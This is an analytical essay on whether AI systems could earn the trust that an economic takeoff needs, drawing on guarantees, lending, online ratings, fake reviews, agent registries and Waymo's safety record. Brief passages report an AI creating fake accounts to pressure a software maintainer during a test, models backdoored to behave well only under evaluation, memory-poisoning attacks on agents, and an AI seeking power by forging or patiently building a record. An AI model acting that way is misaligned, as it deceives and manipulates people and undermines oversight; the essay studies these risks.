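A guarantee can be worth more to a borrower than it costs the guarantor if the guarantor knows more about the risk than the bank does. Suppose a bank sees a 20% chance of losing $1 billion on an unknown tenant, an expected loss of $200 million. A company that has worked with the tenant puts the chance at 4%, an expected loss of $40 million. At any fee between those two sums, the guarantor expects a profit and the borrower pays less than the bank would have charged for the risk. This works only if somebody already knows the tenant well. For a new AI-run company, the obvious candidate is the AI's developer, which has test results and usage records that no bank has seen.

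We can't conclude from one case in a boom that any AI company could find a backer like Google. Fluidstack is also run by people, and it will be years before anyone can say whether it deserved the trust. But the argument that earning trust would slow a takeoff depends on a long wait before the money arrives. This start-up took eleven weeks to sign leases worth $19.2 billion for computing capacity, which is what a takeoff would need most.

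### An AI inside an established company

Suppose the solar company with forty years of accounts has an AI design its next plant. The bank, the landowner and the utility are still dealing with the company, so none of them has to trust the AI when they lend the money, lease the land and connect the plant to the grid. For plants like those the company has built before, there may be no wait for outsiders' trust, whether or not an AI could ever have a record in its own name.

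As in Tadelis's hidden sale, the name stays the same while something behind it changes. Customers will pay the old price until the results differ. If the AI's designs are worse than those of the engineers it replaced, the company will lose a reputation that took forty years to earn. It therefore has good reason to test the AI before relying on it, which moves some of the waiting from its customers to the company itself.

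Earning trust should go faster inside the company. The company can give the AI the briefs for fifty old projects, compare its designs with what the engineers drew, and have those engineers check every new drawing. It doesn't need an outsider's permission for this. Grace's worry about employees whose values nobody can inspect still applies, but for a solar plant, engineers can catch most of what could go wrong by checking the drawings, whatever the AI's values are.

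An established reputation has limits. A bank that lends $200 million for one plant may refuse $20 billion for a hundred, because it could lose much more. And if the AI recommends that the solar company start making medicines, hospitals will know the company only for its solar panels.

Neither limit has to slow the whole economy much. Nearly every line of business already has established companies, so an AI that is good at developing medicines can work for a drug company. And even if counterparties let established companies grow by only 50% a year, output could double in 1.7 years, whereas an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23. (The 50% is invented, and shortages of factories and workers might limit growth long before trust did.) A takeoff can be extremely fast without any company growing a hundredfold in a year, which a bank might well be reluctant to finance.

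### What the lender of a reputation wants

Someone who vouched for everybody would soon lose their reputation. Hsu cites three conditions, from earlier work by Booth and Smith, for an endorsement to be believable: the endorser must have a reputation to lose, that reputation must be worth more than the most it could gain from a single false endorsement, and the newcomer must pay for the help. If an investment bank's reputation is worth $50 million in future business, nobody should take its word on a deal where lying would earn it $80 million. The largest deals therefore need endorsers with the most valuable reputations, and there are few of them.

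Paying for a borrowed reputation changes who owns the result but doesn't take up calendar time. The software company in the MBA Depot example got its money but lost an extra tenth of its shares, and oDesk's agencies took a cut of their members' earnings. An AI company in a hurry would probably accept much worse terms.

Limits on sponsors' exposure could slow a takeoff more. Google's guarantees cover less than half the value of each contract, but they all depend on the same tenant, Fluidstack. If it fails, Google could face claims at all three sites at once. Sponsoring twenty companies that run on one AI model would carry a similar risk, so a sponsor might stop at five. Sponsors also have limited attention. The investors in Hsu's study had about four board seats per partner. Stanton and Thomas suggest that an agency whose founder recruits offline acquaintances can't grow much beyond that circle.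 If AI made it possible to start a million companies in a year, most wouldn't find a sponsor of this kind.

The only companies that a takeoff needs are those that build chips, power stations and laboratories, and rich sponsors would compete to back them. An incumbent may refuse to lend its name to a newcomer that threatens its business, but the newcomer needs only one of the incumbent's rivals to agree. The delay is more serious for projects that no reputable organisation wants to back, such as those where a mistake could kill thousands of people and cost a sponsor far more than it could hope to earn.

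The need for a sponsor is a much bigger obstacle for an AI that wants power for itself, and Lee and Grace's argument is stronger here. A sponsor that learns what the AI is trying to do can refuse to sign anything more, even if it can't escape guarantees it has already given. It may also be able to keep the track record the AI has built. oDesk let an agency remove all the feedback a worker had earned as a member from the worker's profile, yet keep that feedback in its own score. More than 97% of agency relationships lasted for the worker's whole career on the site. Under a similar contract, an AI company could do excellent work for ten years and have no track record to show a bank if its sponsor dropped it.

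## Faster proof, substitutes for trust and forged records

An AI company without a sponsor can still let customers test its work or offer a bank collateral for a loan. A dishonest one can fake a track record. The argument that earning trust would slow a takeoff holds only if all of these fail for the deals a takeoff requires, and each works for some deals.

### One good review

Beginners on oDesk who belonged to no agency usually couldn't get a job without a rating, which they had to work to get. Pallais (2014) tested how a single job would affect such beginners by hiring 952 randomly chosen workers and publishing evaluations of their work (*Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*).

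According to a 2013 draft of the study, the workers did data entry and had asked for $3 an hour or less. Pallais hired them to type census records into a spreadsheet for up to ten hours, and those who did the job got a public score from one to five. For half of the workers, any comment beside the score said only that they had been a pleasure to work with. For the other half, the comment also described their speed, accuracy and punctuality if they scored at least four. Pallais then followed both groups and 2,815 similar applicants she had not hired.

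Among people who had never worked on oDesk, a job followed by a score and a bland comment raised the share who found other work within two months from 12% to 30%. Average earnings over those months, including people who earned nothing, rose from about $10 to $27.

Ten hours of typing is very unlikely to have made anyone a much better worker. Being hired did not by itself attract other employers either. While the job was under way, other employers could see that the workers had been hired but not how well they had done, and the workers were no more likely than the other applicants to find additional jobs. Their advantage appeared in the week after their ratings became visible, which was nine to eleven days after the work began. A record therefore started to help its owner in less than three weeks.

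The detailed comments brought beginners no significant additional benefit, but they raised experienced workers' average earnings from $101 to $187. However, workers whose comments revealed that they had missed the deadline earned about $35 less over the next two months.

Even with one review, 70% of these beginners found no other work within two months. An employer paying $3 an hour risked only a few dollars and some time, so one decent result was often enough. A buyer who wants to be confident of a failure rate below 1% needs 299 decent results, and a bank with $200 million at stake would want more evidence than one good review.

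Pallais explains why employers had not already hired these beginners. An employer who tries out a beginner spends time explaining and checking the work, but every other employer can read the review for free. The beginners stood to gain most, but they couldn't pay for the trial, because oDesk didn't allow negative wages and many lived in poor countries where it was hard to send money to American firms. Hiring each worker cost Pallais an average of $16.64. A well-funded AI company could easily pay its first thousand customers to try it. So for jobs like these, most of the wait comes from a lack of money, and the part that money couldn't remove was less than two weeks.

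Newcomers who fund themselves can run out of money before they earn a reputation. *Reputation premium and reputation management* followed a quarter of all sellers on Taobao, China's largest online marketplace, and found that new ones cut their prices to attract orders and ratings. This reduced their revenue at first and made them less likely to survive later. Only established sellers got a substantial return from a good reputation.

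### Checking the work instead of the worker

Sometimes a customer can check the result and ignore who produced it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, but it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean's tools and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

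They had confirmed four things. The library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools had matched the theorem he proved exactly to the one in Mathlib. Several checking programs, which different people had written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a log of such checks kept on the day of the release. One independent checker verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

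The checkers also guarded against a dishonest author by working on an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original could not have reached. In the earlier formula for a counterparty's expected loss, *d* is the chance of catching a problem beforehand, and here it is so close to one that the other side's likelihood of cheating hardly matters. The certification would have been just as convincing if an unknown AI had posted the proof anonymously.

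This depended on experts having agreed beforehand on what the proof had to show. Few customers can say so exactly what they want. Somebody ordering software to run a chemical plant would have to describe every condition under which a valve must close, and a program can perfectly satisfy a description that leaves something out. Writing and reviewing the description takes people's time. An AI could help, but the customer would still have to judge whether the AI's description is complete.

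A proof also covers only finished work, so it doesn't help a lender predict what a borrower will do later. For example, proving the Riemann hypothesis is no evidence that someone will repay a loan.

Many physical products are harder to check than a proof but easier than a promise. A carmaker can measure in an afternoon how much energy the battery company's cells hold. To find out whether they survive fifteen years of daily charging, it has to charge them 5,475 times, which takes almost two years at eight charges a day. Testing a thousand cells at once shows how much they vary but doesn't shorten the test.

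Engineers can speed up ageing by heating battery cells, but then the carmaker has to trust the calculation that converts weeks at high temperature into years at normal temperature. A very capable AI might improve that calculation, and the carmaker could test it on old cells whose histories it knows. This would shorten the wait without anyone having to trust the battery company, but the test would not reveal a kind of failure that no old cell had ever shown.

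### Covering the loss

A newcomer that nobody can test in time can instead reduce what the other side could lose. Suppose the battery company wants to borrow $10 million for a machine that costs $12 million. If the bank can seize the machine, it relies less on the engineers' honesty and more on the machine's resale price. If a hurried sale would bring only $7 million, the bank could still lose $3 million, so it might lend only $7 million.

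The table sets out who bears the loss under five arrangements of this kind.

| Arrangement | If the newcomer fails | Loss the counterparty still bears | What the newcomer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral for a loan | The lender sells the pledged asset | Any shortfall between the sale price and the debt | An asset that other people want |
| Prepayment for a purchase | The seller already has the money | Almost none, but the newcomer now risks that the seller won't deliver | Cash |
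| Escrow for a sale (a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive) | The third party returns the buyer's money | Lost time, and faults that appear after the seller has the money | Enough cash to make and ship the goods first |
| Insurance | The insurer pays | Anything above the policy's limit or outside its terms | A premium, and an insurer willing to judge the risk |
| A posted bond (a deposit that the newcomer forfeits if it breaks its promise) | The counterparty takes the deposit | Anything above the deposit | Money that it can leave untouched |

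Some of these substitutes only move the problem. An insurer has to decide how likely the newcomer is to fail, and it may ask for the same track record the customer wanted. Like lenders, insurers don't yet have figures for many companies run by AI. In explaining why workers rarely post bonds, Pallais mentions that an employer who gets to keep the deposit has a reason to say the work was bad. A neutral party then has to judge the work, which is hard when the promise was vague.

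eBay tried a version of insurance on a huge scale by promising buyers refunds if goods never came or didn't match their description. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, studied how this buyer protection affected the value of a badge that eBay gave to sellers with good records. Buyers paid extra for goods from sellers with the badge, and the extra amount shrank once the protection was in place. Sellers also improved, and more of the worst ones left.

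So lacking a badge hurt sellers less, but the badge still had some value, presumably because a refund doesn't make up for a birthday present that never arrived. In *Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience*, Che, Katayama and colleagues found a similar trade-off in eBay's car auctions, where a warranty raised the price less if the seller had an established reputation. Among professional dealers, though, they found no significant trade-off.

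Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) argue in *More Trusting, Less Trust?* that buyer protection can also attract cheats, because buyers who know they can get their money back are less careful about whom they buy from. Data from the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese site similar to eBay, fit their model. This seems to conflict with the eBay result, possibly because the outcome depends on who pays for the refunds. Cheats gain nothing if they have to repay the buyer, but they can carry on if the marketplace pays instead. If that is right, protection works best as a replacement for trust when the newcomer bears the loss.

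### Borrowing against chips

CoreWeave, founded in 2017, buys graphics chips and rents them to AI developers and other companies. In March 2026 one of its subsidiaries arranged to borrow up to $8.5 billion. If the loan went bad, the lenders could claim only the subsidiary's assets, mainly its chips and Meta's contract to use them, and not the rest of CoreWeave. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) values the contracts with Meta at $19 billion or more.

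Meta's rent under the contract repays the loan. If Meta stopped paying, the lenders could take the chips and rent them to someone else or sell them. So the customer's credit determines how likely the rent is to stop, and how much the lenders would then recover depends on the chips. If the chips would bring in half of the debt, the lenders expect to lose 1% of their money when the customer has a 2% chance of not paying, but 10% when that chance is 20%.

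The prices of CoreWeave's loans fit this account. Moody's gave the loan backed by Meta's contract an investment-grade rating of A3, and the loan's floating interest rate was 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for dollar loans. In May, CoreWeave borrowed $3.1 billion for chips that would serve two large customers with weaker credit. Moody's rated that loan Ba2, which is below investment grade, and its rate was 4.5 points above SOFR. The difference adds $22.5 million a year in interest for each $1 billion borrowed.

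Friedman, in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt*, argues that customers' credit explains most of the gap in price between these loans, especially since CoreWeave guaranteed the May loan itself and still paid more. But he accepts that selling the May loan to a wider public may have raised its price. A loan that CoreWeave agreed in May 2024 gives a cleaner comparison, because the same agreement set a margin of 6 to 6.5 points for chips serving customers with investment-grade ratings and 13 points for chips serving anyone else.

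Lenders have since begun to rely more on the chips. In August 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years, at a margin of 5.5 points, against customer contracts that last about three years on average. Once those contracts end, the lenders depend on customers renewing or on somebody else wanting chips that are by then several years old. If a takeoff brought much better chips every few months, old ones could quickly lose their value as collateral.

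To follow CoreWeave's example, an AI company would first have to win a customer like Meta, which may itself want to see a track record. But a new company that rents out computing can prove in a few days that its machines work, while it might need years to prove that it will repay $8.5 billion. A contract with such a customer lets it borrow by showing that its machines work instead of showing a long history of repaying debt.

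CoreWeave's own record may have helped lower its borrowing costs. On loans backed by its strongest customers, its interest margin fell from about 6 percentage points to 2.25 in less than two years, though lenders' growing familiarity with such loans could explain much of that. The company still borrowed billions at the high margins of 2024.

### Growing without trust

Most of these arrangements need money in advance, which a newcomer may not have. Suppose a lender will finance 70% of the cost of any equipment it can seize. The battery company then needs $60 million of its own to buy $200 million of equipment. If it has only $3 million, it can buy only $10 million worth, however good its engineers are.

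From then on, its profits determine how fast it grows. If each year it earns 10% of the value of its equipment after paying interest, $200 million of equipment brings in $20 million. Its own capital rises from $60 million to $80 million, enough to support $267 million of equipment. At that rate, the company grows by a third each year and doubles in about 2.4 years. If it earns 30% instead, it doubles every year. These numbers are illustrative and assume that the equipment keeps its value and that somebody can supply more of it.

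In this example, the lender's opinion of the company never improves, but the company still grows quickly, and faster if it is better at its work. According to the trust argument, intelligence can't shorten the wait for trust, but a very capable AI could shorten the wait for capital by earning more. It would still need another way to get deals in which money can't make up for the harm, such as one with the hospital that worries about its patients' privacy.

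### Fake ratings on Taobao

A dishonest newcomer might try to skip the wait by forging a record. For *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues spent two months in 2014 monitoring five websites where Taobao sellers paid people to pose as satisfied customers. More than 11,000 sellers posted at least 219,165 requests for fake purchases. Half of the shops the researchers could identify were no more than eighteen months old.

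The fakes raised shops' reputations quickly. Xu and colleagues compared clothing shops that used these sites with similar shops chosen at random. Over four weeks, the top quarter of the cheating shops gained at least 50 to 82 reputation points, depending on their age, while the top quarter of the others gained at least 5 to 8. For under $100, one site also sold a service that could give a shop in one day the reputation an honest seller would need at least a year to earn.

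Taobao penalised only 89 (2.2%) of the 4,109 cheating sellers the researchers identified, by cancelling their reputation or closing their shops. It may have caught others after the study ended. Sudden jumps in reputation seem to have been riskier. Of twelve sellers the researchers found using the one-day service, Taobao punished two within ten days.

This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can forge a record. But a forged rating did not always bring in business. After the one-day service, the twelve shops' reputation scores stayed flat for 10 to 15 days, which suggests that few new customers came. Buyers may have looked at more than the score. Taobao's payment service, Alipay, also gave them some protection by holding their money until they were happy with the goods, so a shop could attract a buyer with fake ratings and still not get paid.

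The sellers and the fake customers didn't trust one another either, so the websites held deposits from both. The operators of at least two such sites reportedly disappeared with millions of dollars.

Forgery is most useful to a newcomer in small deals, where it would have had the shortest wait for trust anyway. A shopper spending $20 may buy after glancing at a score, while a bank considering a $200 million loan has good reason to pay for checks. The bank can ask for tax records, telephone the company's customers and send someone to look at the factory, and faking all of that is much harder. Forgery becomes more dangerous if newcomers can work up from small deals to large ones, because a cheat could fake the early steps.

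### Two years of good behaviour

A patient cheat can earn a real record instead of faking one. XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files that comes with most versions of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to its maintainer, an unpaid volunteer. Over the next two years, Jia Tan became a maintainer too and could publish new versions. In February 2024 a version came out with a hidden way into computers running it.

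Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it by chance. He noticed that logging in to a computer remotely took about half a second longer than it should, investigated, and made his findings public on 29 March 2024. By then the new version had reached mainly test releases of Linux.

Jia Tan's record was a poor guide to Jia Tan's intentions, as Sobel's model of credibility would predict. But the attacker had to spend more than two years earning it, just as an honest contributor might. The case therefore supports the trust argument on one point, which is that needing a real record slows down cheats too. However, an AI could make the same attempt on a hundred projects at once, and all hundred could succeed in the same month, even though each would still take two years.

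AI systems have already tried cruder versions of this. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project during a test the institute ran in July 2026.

### How gatekeepers respond

When AI makes a signal easy to produce, the people who rely on it change what they ask for. A research paper used to be fairly good evidence that its authors had spent months on a problem and understood it. By September 2026 researchers were sending 40,363 papers a month to arXiv, a website where they share work before journals review it. That was roughly twice as many as two years earlier.

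arXiv had already tightened its rules. Its computer science section had begun to rely on outside peer review for survey articles and opinion papers, according to The Decoder. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors who had clearly not checked what an AI wrote for them, a policy that some experts thought impossible to police at scale, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports. On 1 October it went further and limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes this as a stopgap. Total submissions rose again that month anyway, to 42,152.

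STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, made different changes for 2027. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 for each of the previous two editions.

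A cap like arXiv's makes a long record slower to build. Without one, an AI that wanted 299 papers to its name could post them all in a day. At two a month, it would need twelve and a half years, and running extra copies in parallel would not shorten the wait. An honest newcomer faces the same limit as a fraud. But the cap does much less to slow somebody with one outstanding result, such as Alpöge, who needed only one proof.

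An honest author can make STOC's video in perhaps a day, since someone who understands a paper can explain it straight away. The video is a greater obstacle for an AI with no human author to appear on its behalf. The conference lets authors use AI, so the video adds little delay for a mathematician who works with an AI and understands the result.

A simple calculation shows when changes like these lengthen the wait for everybody. Suppose a customer thinks a new seller is equally likely to be honest or dishonest and wants to be 95% sure before placing a large order. Honest sellers get a good review with probability *h* and dishonest ones with probability *c*. After *n* independent good reviews, the odds that the seller is honest are

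(*h*/*c*)^*n*

to one. The customer needs odds of 19 to one.

If honest sellers get good reviews 95% of the time and dishonest ones 50% of the time, five good reviews are enough. If AI makes fakes so cheap that dishonest sellers get good reviews 90% of the time, the customer needs 55. Honest sellers then have to wait about eleven times as long, although they have done nothing differently. But if the customer finds a new test that honest sellers pass 95% of the time and dishonest ones only 5% of the time, a single pass is enough. (All these percentages are invented.)

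When records are easy to forge, every newcomer has to wait longer to be trusted until gatekeepers find a better test. A good enough test can make the wait shorter than it was before, but gatekeepers don't always find one quickly. Taobao was still failing to catch most of the fake sellers years after the first of those websites opened. In mathematics, though, Lean was ready before AI-written proofs began arriving in large numbers.

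Forgery does less harm to people with older records. A shop that earned a thousand good ratings before fakes became common doesn't have to earn them again. An honest AI company might therefore reach customers sooner by working for that shop or buying it than by opening its own.

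## Whether an AI system can have a reputation of its own

A shop's ratings belong to the shop, but it is less clear who or what would own the ratings of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Suppose a freight broker sets up an agent to book containers. A developer trained the language model inside it. The broker wrote the model's instructions, connected it to shipping companies' booking systems and gave it a file of notes on past jobs. The agent books 500 containers correctly and then sends one to the wrong continent. Customers could hold the mistake against the developer, the model, the broker or the agent as a whole.

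| Record attached to | What it helps to predict | What makes it out of date | Who loses from a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights (the numbers that training produces) | How agents built on this model tend to behave | A new model | The developer, and every other firm using the model |
| The configured agent (the model with its instructions, tools and notes) | The agent's next booking | A change to any part | The broker, unless it can start again under another name |
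| The operator (here, the broker) | How carefully the broker sets up and checks its agents | New owners or managers | The broker |
| The developer | How good its next model is likely to be | A change in how it trains or tests models | The developer |

The agent's own record is the best guide to how it will handle its next booking, but the broker can make that record worthless in a minute by switching models. The broker's record is a weaker guide to any one booking, but it lasts longer, and the broker has money to lose.

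The trust argument assumes that an AI could earn trust if it waited long enough, but waiting won't help an AI that can't have a track record of its own.

### The case against ratings for agents

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation can't work for language-model agents as people now build them. They describe reputation as a feedback loop in which people see how someone behaves, tell others, and give that person more or less work as a result, so the person has a reason to behave well.

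The reputation loop depends on eight conditions. The rated party has to keep one identity, go on behaving much as it did before, and deal with the same people repeatedly. Losing its good name must harm it, and a new name must be hard to get. Other people have to be able to see what it did. Both sides have to remember it, and onlookers have to learn from what happens to those who misbehave. People mostly meet these conditions because each has one body, which nobody can copy, reset or swap. According to Hu and colleagues, four features of AI agents undermine these conditions.

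An agent's parts can change while its name stays the same. The broker could earn 500 good ratings with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one, and customers would still see the ratings.

An AI system's character is also easy to change, since the same weights can behave very differently under different instructions. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues cite, giving a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. Other researchers have trained models that behave well during evaluation and badly once a trigger appears.

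An AI agent's memory can be separated from its model, because the model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. If an operator tells an agent that it went to jail for misconduct, the agent may write a convincing apology, but it loses the lesson when the operator clears the text the model is working from. Notes stored outside the model are a poor substitute, since operators can edit them and attackers can add false ones. One such attack succeeded 98.2% of the time.

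AI agents are very easy to copy, so an operator can delete one with a bad reputation and start an identical one in seconds. A rival can also collect enough of a trusted agent's answers to imitate it, then run the imitation for its own purposes.

These features let a patient cheat work much faster. An agent could do thousands of tiny jobs in a few hours, collect the ratings and then cheat on one large job. Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which someone has two or more distinct personality states. A different personality may take out the next loan under the same name and score.

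They conclude that people should constrain agents in advance instead of rating them afterwards. Cryptography would tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that changing the model, instructions, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and wipe its reputation. Software would compare the agent's behavior with what its operator had declared, and would restrict the agent or shut it down if it strayed, without waiting for complaints. They admit that the design is unfinished. For example, nobody has settled how small a change should count. If adding a line to its notes were enough to wipe an agent's record, the agent could never build one.

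### Who pays when an agent misbehaves

Companies don't have bodies either, yet they have reputations. Hu and colleagues answer that a company's reputation depends on people who do have bodies: shareholders who lose money, managers who may face prosecution and employees who may lose their jobs. This is fair, but the freight broker that uses the AI agent has such people too. Even if the agent doesn't care about losing containers, the broker will lose customers if it keeps happening.

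They accept that holding the operator responsible works today, but expect it to work less well over time. As agents hire other agents, the person who takes the blame may have barely understood or controlled what happened. Eventually some agents may have no operator at all, because another agent started them or their owner abandoned them. They think the web is moving in this direction.

Counterparties can choose whom they deal with, so a bank with $200 million at stake can refuse to lend to an AI agent that nobody is responsible for. Long chains of delegation are harder to handle, but builders already face a version of this problem. A general contractor can promise a customer a sound house without watching the plumber all day, and that promise gives the contractor a strong reason to choose plumbers carefully. Ownerless agents may become common in small online trades without ever getting the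 loans and supply contracts that a takeoff would need.

Another weakness of the argument is that a reputation can help predict an agent's behaviour even if it can't be used to punish the agent. Hu and colleagues say that reputation does both jobs: it informs counterparties about likely behaviour and punishes bad behaviour. Fixed weights prevent an agent from learning from punishment, but they make its past behaviour a better guide to what it will do next. Engineers can similarly learn a lot about an aircraft engine from the history of other engines of the same type, even though engines don't respond to punishment. An AI agent's record can also be informative if its configuration stays the same and it can't tell small jobs from the one worth cheating on.

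Punishment does not require feelings either. Kreps and Wilson's chain store protects its reputation for the sake of later profits, and an agent's owner can have the same reason to protect a reputation.

The paper overstates the harm of punishing all newcomers when new identities are easy to create. It says this would destroy the market, but the penalty on newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model wasted very little.

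The objections are strongest for an agent that acts for itself, with no owner and nothing to lose. Hu and colleagues discuss one possible remedy, the "algorithmic corporation" proposed by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib. People would own it, but AI systems would run it, and it could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. If it cheated, it could lose its computers and money, however often it replaced the model making its decisions.

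The paper's conclusion gives reasons to expect both a slower and a faster takeoff. If it is right, ten years of good bookings would do little for an ownerless agent. The agent would need monitoring that counterparties accept, rather than more time, and engineers who build a good monitoring system for one agent could use it for thousands more. The premise that trust depends on a track record would be false for any agent working under such a system.

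### An open registry of agents

AI agents have been collecting ratings in their own names since January 2026 under ERC-8004, a standard for public registries on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and any account can rate it except those of its owner and authorised operators.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every agent registration and rating on three blockchains, from the registries' launch in late January and early February to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings.

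| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers showing signs of coordinated fake reviewing | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents had little more than a name. Some of the few that listed a service may not have been working, since listing one takes only a line in a file.

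Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers by tracing which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account, and flagged groups of reviewers whose money came from the same source. On BNB Smart Chain, they flagged only about 45 accounts, but these had written 96% of the ratings. A shared source of money isn't proof of fraud, because one platform might open accounts for many separate users. However, the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, repeating the same scores and labels, which looks more like software than customers.

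Among agents with some ratings flagged as fake and others not, the flagged ones raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

Cheating cost almost nothing. For the median agent that Xiong and colleagues examined on each blockchain, one top rating was enough to lift the score above 90 out of 100. Submitting it cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the others. Ruining a good score was just as cheap, because the registry's own summary is a plain average and it accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a reviewer can move the average to any target *t* with a single rating of

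(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero but would hardly have changed the median.

Nobody should have relied on these ratings in May 2026, but the registry lacked protections that other reputation systems have. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task, whereas people who faked ratings on Taobao had to stage a purchase. The designers of ERC-8004 deliberately left the filtering of reviewers to other services, most of which don't exist yet. The part of the system meant for independent checks of agents' work wasn't running. There was also little real business to review. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received 70 cents.

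Xiong and colleagues recommend fairly ordinary fixes, such as requiring proof of payment, limiting each reviewer's influence and making more important scores harder to influence. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments between agents, starts from the trust that honest agents already place in others. If honest agents will risk $500 in total on a group of accounts, adding a thousand fake accounts to the group doesn't raise that limit.

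Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no useful reputation system can resist fake identities if it is symmetric, meaning that it treats all identities alike. Hu and colleagues cite this result against agent reputation, but a bank can avoid the problem by giving more weight to people it already knows.

### Copies that share a record

Copying is a problem for a registry that counts names, but it can greatly help a developer prove that an AI is safe. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they killed no more people per mile than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. The same method produced the earlier buyer's figure of 299 orders, but here the failure is much rarer.

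Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars' safety by test-driving them before release, because a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles required.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) put the total at just over 220 million, which it described as more than 250 human lifetimes of driving. The cars now drive over 4 million miles a week, a rate at which they cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. No human driver could build such a record, and a thousand human drivers couldn't pool their records in the same way, because one person's careful driving is weak evidence about another's.

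According to Waymo, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. They had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. This is the company's own analysis, but it uses crash reports that the company must file with the federal regulator, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation.

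The record is much better evidence about injuries than about deaths. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes alone. If the cars sometimes kill people, 275 million miles won't be enough to measure how often. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate the death rate to within 20%, if that rate is close to the human one. Their hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. At 4 million miles a week, it would take about 42 years.

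The record also applies only to the kind of driving that produced it. The cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes, and the cities they serve get little snow. More miles in Phoenix won't show how they handle a blizzard in Minneapolis. Similarly, buyers who place all their orders in one good season can't tell how a supplier would perform in a bad one.

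Copies of an AI that share a record also share the blame for mistakes. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 human bookkeepers read a new tax rule independently, and each has a 1% chance of misreading it. About ten will get it wrong. If 1,000 copies of one AI do the work instead, there might be a 99% chance that they all get it right and a 1% chance that they all get it wrong. The average number of errors is ten in both cases, but an insurer of the AI has to be ready for 1,000 claims at once. Clients may dismiss a human bookkeeper who makes a mistake, but a mistake by one copy gives them reason to check every copy.

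The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Hu and colleagues cite, found that most of the agents it listed ran on just three families of models. A serious failure in one family could make customers suspicious of hundreds of products whose makers had done nothing wrong. But the developer can correct a fault in every copy at once, which is much faster than retraining 1,000 bookkeepers. The corrected model is slightly different, though, so customers have to decide how much the old record still counts.

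### When an update changes the model

Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware versions when it compares its cars with human drivers because, it says, splitting them by version would leave too few miles in each group for firm conclusions. It uses a separate procedure to decide whether each new version is safe enough to release.

Pooling makes sense if new versions are usually at least as safe as old ones. A more suspicious observer might count only the current version's miles. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every eight weeks, so each version drives 32 million miles. If nobody died in that distance, the observer could be 95% confident only that the death rate was below 9.4 per 100 million miles, which is almost nine times the human rate.

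A compromise is to give old miles partial weight. Let *n* be the number of miles that each version drives, and *w* the fraction of its value that earlier evidence keeps at each update. After many updates, the whole record is worth about

*n* / (1 − *w*)

miles, and it stops growing. If old evidence loses half its value at each update, the record in this example never becomes worth more than 64 million miles, however many years the fleet drives. To reach 275 million, earlier evidence would have to keep at least 88% of its value each time.

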